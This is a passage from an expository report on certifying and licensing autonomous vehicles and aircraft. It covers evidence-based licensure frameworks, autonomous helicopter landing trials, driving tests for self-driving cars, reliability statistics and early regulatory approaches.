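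Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues later applied similar methods to software that assists a pilot. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021) describes their copilot agent for an air taxi, which helps with an unreliable sensor or an aborted landing. They automatically translated the agent into a form that a model checker could read and verified that it met its requirements. The agent did not need to replace a pilot's judgement, because the human pilot kept the final decision.

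### A licence that widens as evidence accumulates

The US Air Force wanted adaptive systems but had no accepted way to approve them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Werner Dahm, then the Air Force's chief scientist, told a conference that nobody could yet verify highly adaptable and autonomous systems. One proposed response, pedigree-based training and licensure, would license a system to operate based on its record of development, training and testing.

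The Air Force Research Laboratory asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, to examine the idea. The resulting proposal, *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), defines a licence as an authority's permission to do a certain kind of task in specified environments. A driving licence does not prove beyond doubt that its holder is safe, and it does not cover buses or motorcycles. An autonomous system would likewise receive a licence for particular missions, places and ways of working with people.

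Their main example is a reconnaissance drone that plans its own flight paths. Tests might show that wind causes most of its problems, because wind pushes the drone off its path and makes its estimates of speed less accurate. Near trees, buildings or utility poles, those errors could cause a collision. The authority could then grant a series of licences:

1. Light winds over flat terrain.
2. Heavier winds or obstructed terrain, but not both.
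3. General operations.

The second step treats the two difficulties separately because a drone that copes with each may still fail when they occur together. The drone could start useful work under the first licence, and its flights would provide evidence for the next. Tate and colleagues apply the same reasoning to human control. An authority might license a drone to fly under close remote control long before licensing it to fly alone.

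Restricting the first licence leaves less to prove, but someone must enforce the restriction. A person licensed to fly only in good weather can read the forecast and stay at home. A drone with the same restriction needs either an operator who does this or a reliable way to measure the wind and respond safely when it rises during a flight.

A restricted licence also helps a machine less than it helps a person, an objection to graduated licences for driverless cars that Fortune reported in 2015. A teenager who practises in good conditions gets better at driving in bad ones, but a car with fixed software improves only when its maker updates it. The developers can learn from the restricted stage, but the car does not. Software that learns in service might improve during this stage, but it would then differ from the version that was licensed.

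### Claims, evidence and the normative oracle

Tate and colleagues would support each licence with a set of dependability cases, which work like safety cases but also cover matters such as reliability, security and mission success. For example, the claim that a drone will not crash into obstacles might rest on a narrower claim that it can detect buildings in flight. The evidence could include formal proofs, test results, records of earlier use and the developer's track record.

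Much of the test evidence would come from what they call a normative oracle, a means of judging whether a system's behaviour was good. It has three parts, which they compare to marking an examination:

- The "answer key" is a standard of desirable and undesirable behaviour.
- The "grader" is a method of comparing what the system did with that standard.
- The "score" is the result, which may be a pass or fail or a number.

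If a drone is supposed to hold an airspeed of 20 metres per second, the answer key might allow an error of 3 per cent, so any speed from 19.4 to 20.6 would be acceptable. The grader checks the measured speed once a second. If 570 of 600 readings are within the range, the score is 95 per cent.

Other oracles could check the whole mission, the cooperation between the drone and its operator, or the voltage on one circuit. Engineers would program as many of these checks as possible, and experts would do the rest by watching. Even when a system passes a test, small differences from the standard can show engineers where a problem is developing.

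A test oracle can sometimes check the outcome without specifying the right action beforehand. Testers can easily see that a vehicle is stuck, for example, even if choosing a good path across rough ground is difficult. Similarly, testers of an adaptive flight controller could judge the resulting flight without predicting each command, but they would still need a standard for acceptable flight after damage.

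Developers can also build an oracle into the finished product as a run-time monitor. Tate and colleagues warn that the product then needs a new oracle to judge the monitor. They cite a fault in the Boeing 787 equipment that broadcasts the aircraft's position. Developers had turned a check for misaligned data packets into a routine that corrected them, but they set no standard for the routine and did not track its performance, so they did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

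### The testbed and the licence that expires

Tate and colleagues would first apply the oracles in a virtual testbed, where the system's real code runs in a simulated environment. If a module is not ready, an idealised model can stand in. For example, engineers could test a route planner before the drone had a working camera, then replace the idealised camera model with the real software and see how much the score falls. People could play operators or adversaries. Tate and colleagues would then apply the same oracles to physical tests.

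After the system enters service, monitors would keep comparing its decisions with the standard. If the mismatch grew, the operator might recall that drone for new tests. It might also be tested at fixed intervals, as pilots are. If a system that learns has become worse, the new licence might cover fewer missions, or the operator might restore the software to its original state. Tate and colleagues accept that testing such a system may never end.

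This part of the framework suits adaptive software better than the usual approval of a fixed version does. Each drone could hold its own licence, as a pilot does, and keep or lose it depending on what it had learned. Testing would be expensive, because 1,000 drones that learn separately could need 1,000 sets of tests. Between tests, the authority would depend on the monitors to detect a dangerous change.

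If the requirements changed, developers would have to alter the system and then rebuild any argument that the change had invalidated. Tate and colleagues call this a "double effort". They hoped for a theory that would show which evidence remained valid, but none existed in 2016.

### What the framework keeps from software certification

The comparison with a driving licence might suggest that Tate and colleagues wanted to judge a system by its performance alone. Their list of necessary activities shows otherwise:

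| Activity in the 2016 framework | Nearest equivalent for human pilots | Nearest equivalent for software |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit requirements for safety and effectiveness | None, because pilots have no specification | High-level requirements in DO-178C |
| Formal methods during development | None | DO-333 |
| Normative models of behaviour | An examiner's marking standards | Expected test results |
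| Virtual testbed | Flight simulator | Simulation of models under DO-331 |
| Run-time monitoring | A second pilot | Run-time assurance under ASTM F3269 |
| Periodic recertification | Proficiency checks | Change impact analysis after each modification |

The first two activities have no equivalent in a pilot's licence, and the rest of the framework depends on the first. An oracle has to reflect what users want, so somebody must write down their requirements precisely enough for a program to check the system against them. Tate and colleagues found that ordinary practice seldom produced requirements complete and unambiguous enough to generate oracles automatically. Engineers would also have to make a requirement testable if they could not prove that the system met it. This is more than DO-178C requires, because the team must specify good behaviour for the whole system and for how it works with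 people.

In a companion volume by Tate and colleagues, James Edmonson and Sagar Chaki argue that testing covers too few situations to justify trusting a machine with life-and-death decisions. They consider formal methods the only robust way to analyse such decisions, although they admit that many systems are too large for existing tools. They would do most of this analysis before deployment, because checks during operation could delay urgent decisions. Where a proof is not feasible, they suggest a Simplex monitor.

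Tate later rejected the idea behind the neuron argument more directly in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (2019), using the example of a vehicle that hits a tree. The vehicle may have failed to see the tree, to recognise it as a tree, to understand that trees are solid, or to plan a path around it. It may also have hit the tree deliberately to avoid something worse. Testers would need instruments that distinguish these causes, because a system that acts well for the right reasons is more likely to act well in a situation nobody tested.

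That is a strong reason to look inside the system, but some systems are much easier to inspect than others. A rule-based agent can store "tree ahead" as a separate belief. A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may have nothing so clearly labelled. The framework is therefore most promising for designs that engineers can already understand, while the argument about neurons appeals mainly to people who want approval for designs that engineers cannot understand.

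The framework was a research plan, with no worked example of a licence to support it. Tate and colleagues said that existing methods were not good enough to put learning systems into service. Even for safety, the most developed area, they found few practical ways to combine licences for separate modules into a licence for the whole system. The framework's main contribution was to add continued testing and limits on use to the older requirements for specification and proof.

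### Approval in stages, as for medicines

London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, start from the premise that an autonomous car needs approval both as a vehicle and as a driver. Vehicle tests, such as brake tests, measure performance under defined conditions, while a driving test relies on the assumption that a person who knows the rules and completes a simple course can handle most of what happens on a real road.

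They doubt that either test can cover the driver's task of recognising the situation. With ordinary cruise control, the driver decides whether the road is suitable and switches the system on. An autonomous car has to make that judgement itself, in situations that its designers could not list beforehand. London and Danks compare this with the position of doctors who have a promising new drug but do not know all the conditions in which it works. They propose three stages of testing:

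| Stage | Where | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Early-phase | Simulation and closed courses | Find the conditions in which the vehicle fails, and predict where it should be reliable |
| Transitional | Selected real roads, with easy conditions first | Check those predictions and discover situations the developers missed |
| Confirmatory | Ordinary use under close supervision | Measure reliability over an adequate period |

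The regulator would approve the vehicle only for conditions in which the vehicle had met its targets. The regulator would then keep monitoring it, as drug regulators watch for side effects in approved drugs.

London and Danks would approve an "ensemble" rather than the vehicle alone. The ensemble includes the hardware, the software, and the developers' assumptions about where and how people will use them. If a delivery truck that travels between an airport and a few depots starts delivering to any address in a city, it becomes part of a different ensemble and needs a new evaluation, even if its code hasn't changed. This usefully corrects procedures that check only for software changes.

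It also explains why they give little weight to a claim such as two million miles without an accident, because the figure does not show how many of those miles involved snow, roadworks or crowds. Developers would have to choose test conditions deliberately and report how often the vehicle met something they had not predicted.

London and Danks's scheme would need a regulator with the power to block sales, demand changes to approved vehicles, and require companies to disclose data from every stage of development. They accept that this would slow some companies down, and that companies would probably resist it or try to gain influence over the regulator. But they expect it to increase public trust, because a few badly made vehicles could otherwise discredit the whole industry.

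The comparison with medicine fails on consent, because pedestrians cannot refuse to share a street with an experimental car the way patients can refuse to join a drug trial. London and Danks acknowledge this but reply that some learning on public roads is unavoidable, so it is better to have a regulator who can stop the experiment. An aircraft developer could reduce the risk to bystanders by starting with cargo flights over empty land, though other aircraft might still be nearby.

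A second difference, which matters more for adaptive systems, is that a drug's formula stays the same throughout its trials, while developers change software constantly. London and Danks would re-evaluate an ensemble whenever any part of it changed. A car that received monthly updates would be under review much of the time, and one that learned continuously might never finish its review. Like DO-178C, their scheme therefore works best for software that stays fixed for long periods.

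In the same month, a developer of autonomous shuttles also supported the idea in a World Economic Forum article (2018), making the same comparison with medical trials.

### An examination for software

The most literal proposals would make the machine take a test. Human driving tests mostly assess vision, knowledge of the rules, and physical skill at controlling a car. In 2015, Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle suggested testing self-driving cars, according to the University of Michigan's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* They argued that the cars would vary in ability, much as people do, because manufacturers would use different sensors, maps and software.

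Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, has proposed adapting the examinations for human operators to autonomous systems. According to Physics Today's *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (2026), she saw military accidents caused by miscommunication between people and machines, in which it was unclear who was in control. The pilot's examination is a better model than the ordinary driving test, even for a car, because the examiner can simulate such a failure and watch the response, while a driving test includes hardly any emergencies.

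Roboff's article in Aviation Week goes furthest in applying the comparison to neural networks. He compares ground school to a network's training data, and the check flight to the simulators and procedures used to test it. Authorities would then need one standard for judging whether the training data represent the real world and another for judging whether the tests are demanding enough.

Licensing autonomous pilots like human pilots brings back the problem of complete specification. A flying school can leave much out of its syllabus because its students arrive with years of experience of weather, machines and other people, whereas a network has only its training data. To decide whether the data are sufficient, or to design a sufficient check flight, somebody must describe the conditions the aircraft will meet, including rare ones.

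Examiners can test software thousands of times in a simulator, and as long as the software does not change, the result applies to every identical copy rather than to a single pilot. An examination for software could therefore be far longer and harder than one for humans, although its value would depend on how closely the simulator matched real flight.

Some supporters of licensing want a test to check only basic competence. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's Mcity test centre, proposed a driver's test of this kind. Fortune (2024) reports his view that companies ready for large-scale deployment should pass it easily, and that no test could prevent every crash. Such a test could keep poor systems off the road without showing that the others were safe enough, so it could be used alongside a safety case or DO-178C.

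In March 2026, Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues suggested in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* that familiar routines such as driving exams may build public trust better than technical checklists do. This is plausible, since far more people have taken a driving test than have read a safety standard. But people trust the test because they know roughly how a person who passes it will behave on other roads, and they do not yet know this about a machine.

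## Trials of licence-style tests and what they showed

Few autonomous systems have taken anything like a pilot's or driver's test. The fullest account is of a UH-1 helicopter that chose its own landing spots in fields and desert, a task the US Navy and Marine Corps reserve for qualified pilots. In *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, Costello, Jewell and Xu judged its flights first against written requirements, as testers judge equipment, and then by pilot opinion. The helicopter met the requirements but did not satisfy the pilots.

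### A pilots' checklist becomes a set of limits

When military helicopter pilots land away from a prepared site, they work through a checklist called SWEEP, which stands for size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power. They judge the site from about 200 feet up and keep judging it until touchdown. On a steep slope, for example, one skid touches first, and the helicopter can pivot around it and roll over. Trainees complete 17 training events and 36 flight hours of this kind of landing before they can qualify.

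Costello and Xu, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, turned the checklist into limits within which software could choose a landing spot for itself. They proposed eight pass-or-fail checks for the H-60, a family of military helicopters:

| Check | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Size | A circle 75 feet across |
| Slope | At most 5 degrees nose to tail and 2 degrees side to side |
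| Obstruction | Nothing in the circle that would hinder a safe landing |
| Wind | Headwind of 2 to 20 knots, crosswind under 5 knots |
| Power | 10 per cent in reserve throughout the approach |
| Elevation | Below 3,000 feet |
| Way in | A valid route to a hover over the site |
| Escape route | A valid route back to the starting point from anywhere on the approach |

Eight pass-or-fail checks have 256 possible combinations of results, and the helicopter may land only if all eight pass. If a check fails during the approach, the helicopter flies the escape route and tries elsewhere, or goes home when fuel runs low. On an empty football field, many spots between the goalposts would pass. The certifier would not need to predict which spot the software would pick, because the approval would rest on the software being unable to land unless every check passed.

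Costello and Xu showed the scheme to four naval commanders with experience of qualifying pilots. All four agreed that the checks would be enough, provided the assumptions behind them held. One assumption was that the software could tell a threatening obstruction from a harmless one. Most of the checks compare a measurement with a number, but the obstruction check uses the word "hinder", which requires a pilot's judgement to apply. The numbers can also be wrong. For example, the wind limit, taken literally, forbids landing in still air.

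### Thirty-three landings in Virginia

Aurora Flight Sciences had built the UH-1's decision software for the Office of Naval Research as a technology demonstration. Its engineers did not design it around SWEEP, but the software did cover size, slope, wind and escape route. It mapped the ground with a laser scanner. It looked for a clear circle 10 metres in radius with another 10 metres free of obstacles around it, and a slope of less than 3 degrees, half what the UH-1 can handle. The FAA let the helicopter fly on condition that a qualified pilot was always on board.

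Costello and colleagues treated six flights at the Quantico Marine base, between December 2017 and January 2018, as a developmental test, which checks whether a product meets its contract. The test team placed equipment cases on the ground to see whether the software would avoid them, and drove a golf cart into the landing area during approaches to see whether the helicopter would break off. The helicopter made 33 autonomous landings, and the safety pilot never had to abort one for breaking the requirements. The pass mark was 25, but clearing it means little because Costello and colleagues set it themselves after the flights.

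The trials also revealed some weaknesses. On one flight the software picked a spot too close to a road and another too close to people. Both spots met every requirement, but the pilot chose better ones, because the software stopped searching as soon as it found a valid spot. On another flight the helicopter strayed outside its planned escape route because the plan did not match how the aircraft could manoeuvre. Nothing dangerous happened, but this is arguably the more serious fault for an approval based on limits, which depends on the aircraft staying inside them.

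### Sandbags and tumbleweed

In April and May 2018 the helicopter flew 15 times at Twentynine Palms, a Marine base in the Californian desert, partly to resupply Marines on exercise. Costello and colleagues treated these flights as an operational test, meaning a test of whether a product can do its job in realistic conditions. The Marines chose the landing areas, and the safety pilot's opinion replaced the contract as the standard.

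The developers counted 46 autonomous landings by the helicopter, although their flight-by-flight list adds up to 47. One of their main worries had been that the laser scanner would mistake dust for an obstacle, but the helicopter landed safely even when dust completely hid the ground from the pilot.

Ordinary desert objects caused more trouble:

- On the first flight the software accepted only two of four landing areas. The pilot thought the helicopter could have landed in the others, with careful work by the crew.
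- At a dirt runway, Marines had laid out sandbags to show where to land. The software classed the sandbags as obstacles and chose another spot, so the pilot took over and landed where the Marines wanted.
- On a delivery of drinking water, the software could not find a valid spot among the plants, and the pilot had to land by hand.

The software counted any object 11 inches high as an obstacle. Many of these objects were small shrubs or tumbleweeds, and a pilot would know that the air from the rotor would blow the tumbleweeds away.

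Senior naval officers who qualify pilots reviewed the results and all agreed that the system was not fit to make a qualified pilot's decisions. Costello and colleagues concluded that the Navy would not clear it for the mission. They thought it could do the task in controlled conditions but lacked the judgement a pilot uses when conditions are not what the programmers expected.

The evidence for that conclusion is narrower than it sounds. None of the software's decisions would have been unsafe, and the same test pilot flew every flight. The system was a demonstrator with deliberately wide margins, and engineers could raise the 11-inch limit in an afternoon. Most of the problems came from an overly strict specification. Costello and colleagues also say the software could not handle compound malfunctions, but nearly all the failures they describe from the desert concern obstacles and the choice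 of spot.

Even so, the officers had a point. A pilot knows why the obstacle rule exists and can see that it does not apply to a tumbleweed, whereas this software could only reject the landing site. Rejecting a site is safe when the helicopter has plenty of fuel and another field nearby. A helicopter with neither needs a pilot who can pick the least bad place to land, and the limits in the table do not help with that choice.

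The checks also depend on what the sensors detect. In the thesis *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, Costello adds that as sensors degrade, the system reaches a point where its information about its surroundings is too poor for sound decisions. Costello used simulation to show that engineers could measure where that point lies.

### Google's drive around Las Vegas

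The best-documented road test is much shorter. On 1 May 2012, officials from Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles tested a self-driving Toyota Prius in Las Vegas under the state's new rules for autonomous cars. Harris's *How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test* reconstructs the drive from records obtained under freedom of information law.

Google chose the 22-kilometre route and had mapped the area beforehand. Chris Urmson, one of its engineers, sat in the driver's seat, with a colleague beside him and two examiners in the back. For each situation, the examiners noted whether the car drove itself, needed some help or handed control to Urmson.

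The company also limited the conditions the car could face. It told the department that its cars did not operate in snow, ice or dense fog, and that a human took over at railway crossings without signals. The drive included no roundabouts. Bruce Breslow, who ran the department and was one of the examiners, wrote to colleagues that they could not fail an applicant over a roundabout if the company said its vehicle could not yet handle one.

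The car did well in ordinary traffic. It stopped for pedestrians, merged onto a freeway, and dropped back when a bicycle weaved in front of it. But at some roadworks it switched back and forth between automatic and manual control, then braked to a halt, and Urmson had to take over. The other examiner noted that it also needed help with some turns. In all, Google's engineers took control twice.

After a further demonstration in Carson City, the department issued the country's first licence for testing a self-driving car. According to KQED's *Nevada Approves License For Google to Test Self-Driving Cars on Public Streets*, officials said the demonstrations showed the car was as safe as a human driver, or perhaps safer. Two short drives on chosen routes could not show that, and a learner whose instructor had to take the wheel twice would normally fail. The demonstrations make more sense as grounds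 for further testing with an engineer on board, which is what the licence allowed.

### What examiners take for granted

An examiner learns something if a human has to take over twice during a machine's driving test, but a clean test is much weaker evidence about a machine than about a person, because the human test leaves out skills that almost everyone has. Sivak and Schoettle (2015), in *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, give visual pattern recognition as an example. No US state tests whether a learner can recognise a fallen power line or a flooded road, presumably because all humans are good at such things, but they thought computers of the time might miss both.

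Human licensing also sets a minimum age, which authorities use as a rough sign of maturity. A 15-year-old who flies flawlessly cannot get a private pilot certificate in the United States. *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020) identifies maturity of judgement as the problematic part of the driving test for self-driving cars, because nobody knows how to check that a system is "old enough to drive".

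Examiners likewise rely on people to know when to break a rule. Sivak and Schoettle point out that merging at the speed limit can be dangerous when other traffic is much faster. They ask whether a self-driving car should pass its test by obeying the law or by breaking it as careful drivers do. A programmer has to settle that question, whereas an examiner can leave it vague for a human learner.

In a later experiment, reported in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a Driver Licensing Test at Mcity and ran it in simulation on Autoware, an open-source driving program. The test has 14 scenarios, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing. Liu and colleagues graded the cases in each scenario by how hard the car would have to brake compared with human drivers in recorded traffic, and ran each case three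 times. A collision in any run fails that scenario and therefore the whole test.

Autoware passed six of the 14. Its results with pedestrians are the most revealing:

| Scenario | Cases | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on a marked crossing | 50 | 50 |
| Pedestrian crossing elsewhere | 33 | 7 |

Autoware's stopping for pedestrians at a crossing did not show that it would stop for one in the middle of the road. An examiner could safely assume that a human driver who stopped at the crossing would also try to stop in the second case. In one test that Autoware failed, the pedestrian was nearly 15 metres away at the start, which Liu and colleagues rated as low risk, but the car braked late and weakly.

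Autoware is a research platform, and Liu and colleagues accept that it may not match commercial systems. They also tested a Tesla on a track in two of the scenarios, including a dummy child crossing away from a marked crossing, and the car passed all ten cases. This result is encouraging, but a car that fails a quarter of such cases would still pass ten in a row about one time in 18.

### How little 1,500 hours can prove

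The calculation that puts a test for 10⁻⁹ at about 3 billion hours also works in reverse. For a record of n hours without a failure, it gives the highest hourly failure rate λ that remains plausible, with 95 per cent confidence:

λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If an autonomous pilot flew an airline captain's usual 1,500 hours without a failure, the rule would give 3/1,500, so the true rate could still be as high as one failure in 500 hours.

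| Record without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 hours (a practical test) | 1.5 per hour |
| 40 hours (minimum for a private pilot) | 1 in 13 hours |
| 1,500 hours (usual minimum for an airline captain) | 1 in 500 hours |
| 3 million hours | 1 in a million hours |
| 3 billion hours | 1 in a billion hours |

The last row corresponds to the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a catastrophic failure, and the third row falls short of it by a factor of two million. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that scientific grounds support only relatively modest claims of reliability.

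The rule applies to human pilots as well, and 1,500 hours prove just as little about a new captain considered alone. But an authority also has the records of earlier pilots who had similar training and passed similar tests. They have flown an enormous number of hours, and the authority knows how often they crashed, so the examination only has to confirm that the candidate belongs to that group. New software has no comparable group, which leaves the authority with little besides the software's own record.

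In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli used published data on six programs to examine whether developers could do better by fixing each fault as it appears and projecting the improvement forward. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. For a flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second, they assumed a maximum failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach that level, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

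Their calculation assumes that the chance of failure per input stays constant between fixes. In a controller that learns in flight, that chance changes over time. When it changes, they note, testers need even more hours to measure it at each stage.

### One fault in every copy

A licence for software would normally cover a whole fleet. Suppose one pilot in 1,000 would react wrongly to a rare situation that arises once in 10,000 flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would meet that situation 300 times a year, and pilots would react wrongly about 0.3 times a year. If the fleet's software had the same weakness, it would react wrongly all 300 times, unless someone grounded the aircraft first.

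This objection is partly about the spread of outcomes. If the chance that the software has the weakness is also one in 1,000, the expected number of accidents is the same as with human pilots, but the accidents would all come together. However, engineers can correct every copy of the software after one accident, while retraining 1,000 pilots is slower and less certain. Whether this advantage outweighs the risk of clustered accidents depends on how quickly someone notices the fault and how many people are on board the first aircraft where it appears.

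Updates cause a different problem, because a failure-free record applies only to the software version in use at the time. If the fleet received new software every month, each version would fly about 250,000 hours, enough to rule out only failure rates above one in 83,000 hours. A developer would need a change impact analysis to argue that an update changed only one small part and that the old record still counts for the rest, and a performance-based licence was supposed to make that analysis unnecessary.

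Developers can also train a system to pass the test. Human learners do this too when they practise on the examiner's usual route, but most of what they learn helps them on other roads. Software tuned to one mapped route, or to 14 published scenarios, may drive no better anywhere else. Liu and colleagues reduce this risk in the second part of their assessment by changing where the other vehicles start and how they behave on every lap.

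### Simulation and its blind spots

That second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, is also the most developed answer to the shortage of test hours. It puts the car in simulated city traffic, makes dangerous events far more common than on real roads, and corrects for this in the result. Suppose a reckless manoeuvre happens once every 100,000 miles on real roads and once every 100 miles in the simulator. Each crash it causes in the simulator counts as one-thousandth of a crash. The estimate is still right on average, but it takes much less driving.

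Liu and colleagues ran about 3,500 laps in roughly 936 hours. They estimated that Autoware would crash 3 times in 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. They also found faults that nobody had thought to look for. In one small roundabout, the car got stuck permanently when another vehicle entered at a particular relative position. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

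Butler and Finelli saw little hope of speeding up tests of flight-control software, which handles ten or more inputs a second and already uses most of its computer's capacity. Cheap computing has weakened that objection. About 340 simulators, each running 1,000 times faster than real time, could simulate 3 billion flight hours in a year. Engineers would still need an automatic way to tell whether each outcome was acceptable.

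The harder problem is that a simulator can't test a system against hazards it leaves out, and an event can be given extra weight only if someone has included it. In Liu and colleagues' version, simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, very close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records. That is good evidence that the simulator reproduces ordinary crashes between vehicles, but it isn't evidence about hazards missing from the simulator. The developers of the helicopter's software tested it at Quantico with equipment cases. A simulator built by the same team would probably have contained equipment cases too, in which case three billion simulated hours would not have revealed the problem with sandbags.

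### Limits, monitoring and minimum standards

Restricting where a system operates makes a short record more useful. One failure every 500 hours would be intolerable in an airliner. But if a cargo drone with the same failure rate flew over land so empty that only one failure in 10,000 hurt anybody, it would hurt someone once every 5 million hours.

Sivak and Schoettle supported a licensing test but rejected the usual reason for graduated licences, because a car does not improve with practice as a teenager does. Driving by day, for example, does not give it the sensors it needs at night. They accepted a provisional licence if the maker chose to exclude driving in conditions such as darkness and snow. The maker could later upgrade the car and put it through an unrestricted test. Their reasoning is weaker for software than for missing hardware, since developers can retrain software on data from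 the easy stage.

In the desert flights, wide margins helped to keep the helicopter's landings safe but also stopped it from delivering the water.

Monitoring in service provides more operating hours than any test programme can. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly 3 million hours a year, so after one year without a failure its operator could claim a rate below one in a million hours. Reaching one in a billion would take 1,000 years, but close calls would reveal many problems sooner than accidents would. The method requires all copies of the system to be alike, which rules out copies that learn separately. Passengers or bystanders also bear the risk while the evidence accumulates.

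The most convincing defence of a short test is that it only needs to catch bad systems. Suppose a test has 50 independent cases and allows no failures:

| Failure rate per case | Chance of passing all 50 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.5 per cent |
| 1 in 100 | 61 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 per cent |

The test rejects nearly every system in the first row. It can barely distinguish systems in the third row from ones that never fail, although one failure in 1,000 dangerous situations might still be too many.

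Liu's 2024 proposal for a national driver's test in the United States is modest. The examples in Transport Topics' *Expert Proposes Driver's Test for Autonomous Vehicles* are basic: turning left across traffic without a green arrow, halting at a stop sign, and giving way to a small pedestrian. Autoware's results suggest that even such basic tests are worth running. According to an opinion article in The Hill, Mcity's licensing test also exposed several faults in commercial systems, whose makers then had to refine the software. The danger is that people may misinterpret a pass, as when Nevada's officials compared Google's car with a human driver.

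### Tests in use by 2026

Some developers have taken such tests though no national rule required it. Michigan Engineering announced in *Automated shuttle planned for Detroit starts safety testing at Mcity* (November 2023) that a shuttle would go through both parts of Mcity's assessment before carrying passengers in the city. The tests combined the real vehicle with computer-simulated people and traffic. Liu said in 2024 that Europe and China already had basic tests run by third parties, while the United States relied on companies to certify themselves.

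The largest step since then is a United Nations regulation for fully driverless vehicles, adopted on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation requires a vehicle to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News (2026), and manufacturers must provide evidence of this from simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. They must also record safety data and keep monitoring and reporting on performance after release.

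When the drafts came before the UN's vehicle regulators in March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the group behind them explained that they relied more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer therefore has to argue that its vehicle matches a competent driver, with test drives as part of the evidence, rather than pass a driving test in the usual sense.

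## How regulators responded before deep learning

The UN regulation of 2026 allows a vehicle to drive without a human driver, but regulators rarely went that far between the early 1990s and 2016. In aviation, they limited software to advising people, required a pilot who could take over, or funded research into how it might one day be approved. In the United States, officials also began to ask whether the law could treat software as the driver of a road vehicle.

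### Software that gives advice

In 1994 the FAA published a chapter on artificial intelligence for aircraft in its handbook on validating digital systems. The chapter covered expert systems and was reference material for engineers, so it created no new requirements. Applicants still had to satisfy the airworthiness rules, normally through DO-178B. A conference paper by Saunders and Saraceni (1993), based on a report for the FAA's Technical Center, had already reviewed AI technology, its uses in avionics and the certification issues it raised.

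Expert systems are awkward to certify because their rules come from specialists. A mechanic may say that low oil pressure with a normal oil temperature usually means a faulty sensor, and a programmer turns that into a rule. The mechanic's judgement replaces a specification, so a reviewer has nothing independent to compare the rule with. Specialists may disagree, and adding one rule can change the conclusions drawn from the others. A system that takes 20 yes-or-no symptoms as input has 1,048,576 possible combinations. A computer can quickly list the combinations that no rule covers, but judging each diagnosis would take a specialist nearly nine years of full-time work at one minute per diagnosis.

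A system's mistakes matter less if a person decides whether to act on its advice. Suppose a system gives wrong advice once in 1,000 uses, and the crew overlooks one in 100 of these mistakes. The crew then acts on wrong advice once in 100,000 uses. This only works if the crew has another way to check the advice. If they have come to trust the system and overlook half of its mistakes, they act on wrong advice once in 2,000 uses.

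Failures of an advisory function are usually less severe than failures of one that controls the aircraft, so an advisory function usually has a lower design assurance level. That gave manufacturers a reason to start with advisory functions even without a rule requiring it. Maintenance was an obvious choice because a mechanic on the ground has time to check a diagnosis. In *Identification of artificial Intelligence (AI) applications for maintenance, monitoring, and control*, Adkisson (1994) looked for ways to use AI to maintain the FAA's own ground facilities. The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, had a maintenance computer that used a model of how faults spread to work out which part had failed. Kurd and Kelly found that neural networks also mostly stayed in advisory roles.

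EASA has since built its approach to AI around the same idea. Its 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people (Level 1) or shares tasks with them (Level 2), and leaves more independent systems (Level 3) for later. It also excludes software that learns in service. In November 2025, EASA released its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI for consultation.

### A pilot who can take over

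Unmanned aircraft were a harder case, because they had no pilot on board to advise. Four documents set out authorities' views on letting such aircraft fly themselves. The earliest, JAA/Eurocontrol's *UAV Task-Force Final Report* (2004), came from a group of European aviation authorities, air traffic specialists and manufacturers. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, published *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)*, also called Circular 328, in 2011. The FAA's *Integration of Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) in the National Airspace System* (2013) was a roadmap for the United States. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) had been revising its guidance, CAP 722, since 2002, and published the sixth edition, *Unmanned Aircraft System Operations in UK Airspace*, in 2015.

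| Document | Position on fully autonomous flight | What the pilot must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| JAA/Eurocontrol, 2004 | Postponed until authorities had certified less autonomous aircraft | Monitor the flight and intervene, at least at first |
| ICAO, 2011 | Left out of plans for shared airspace, though states could allow it separately | Intervene at any time, and take direct responsibility for safety |
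| FAA, 2013 | Not permitted, in a list of assumptions that exempted small drones kept within sight | Control or override one aircraft |
| CAA, 2015 | No explicit ban, but every aircraft needed a remote pilot in command | Take control within a few seconds, possibly of several aircraft |

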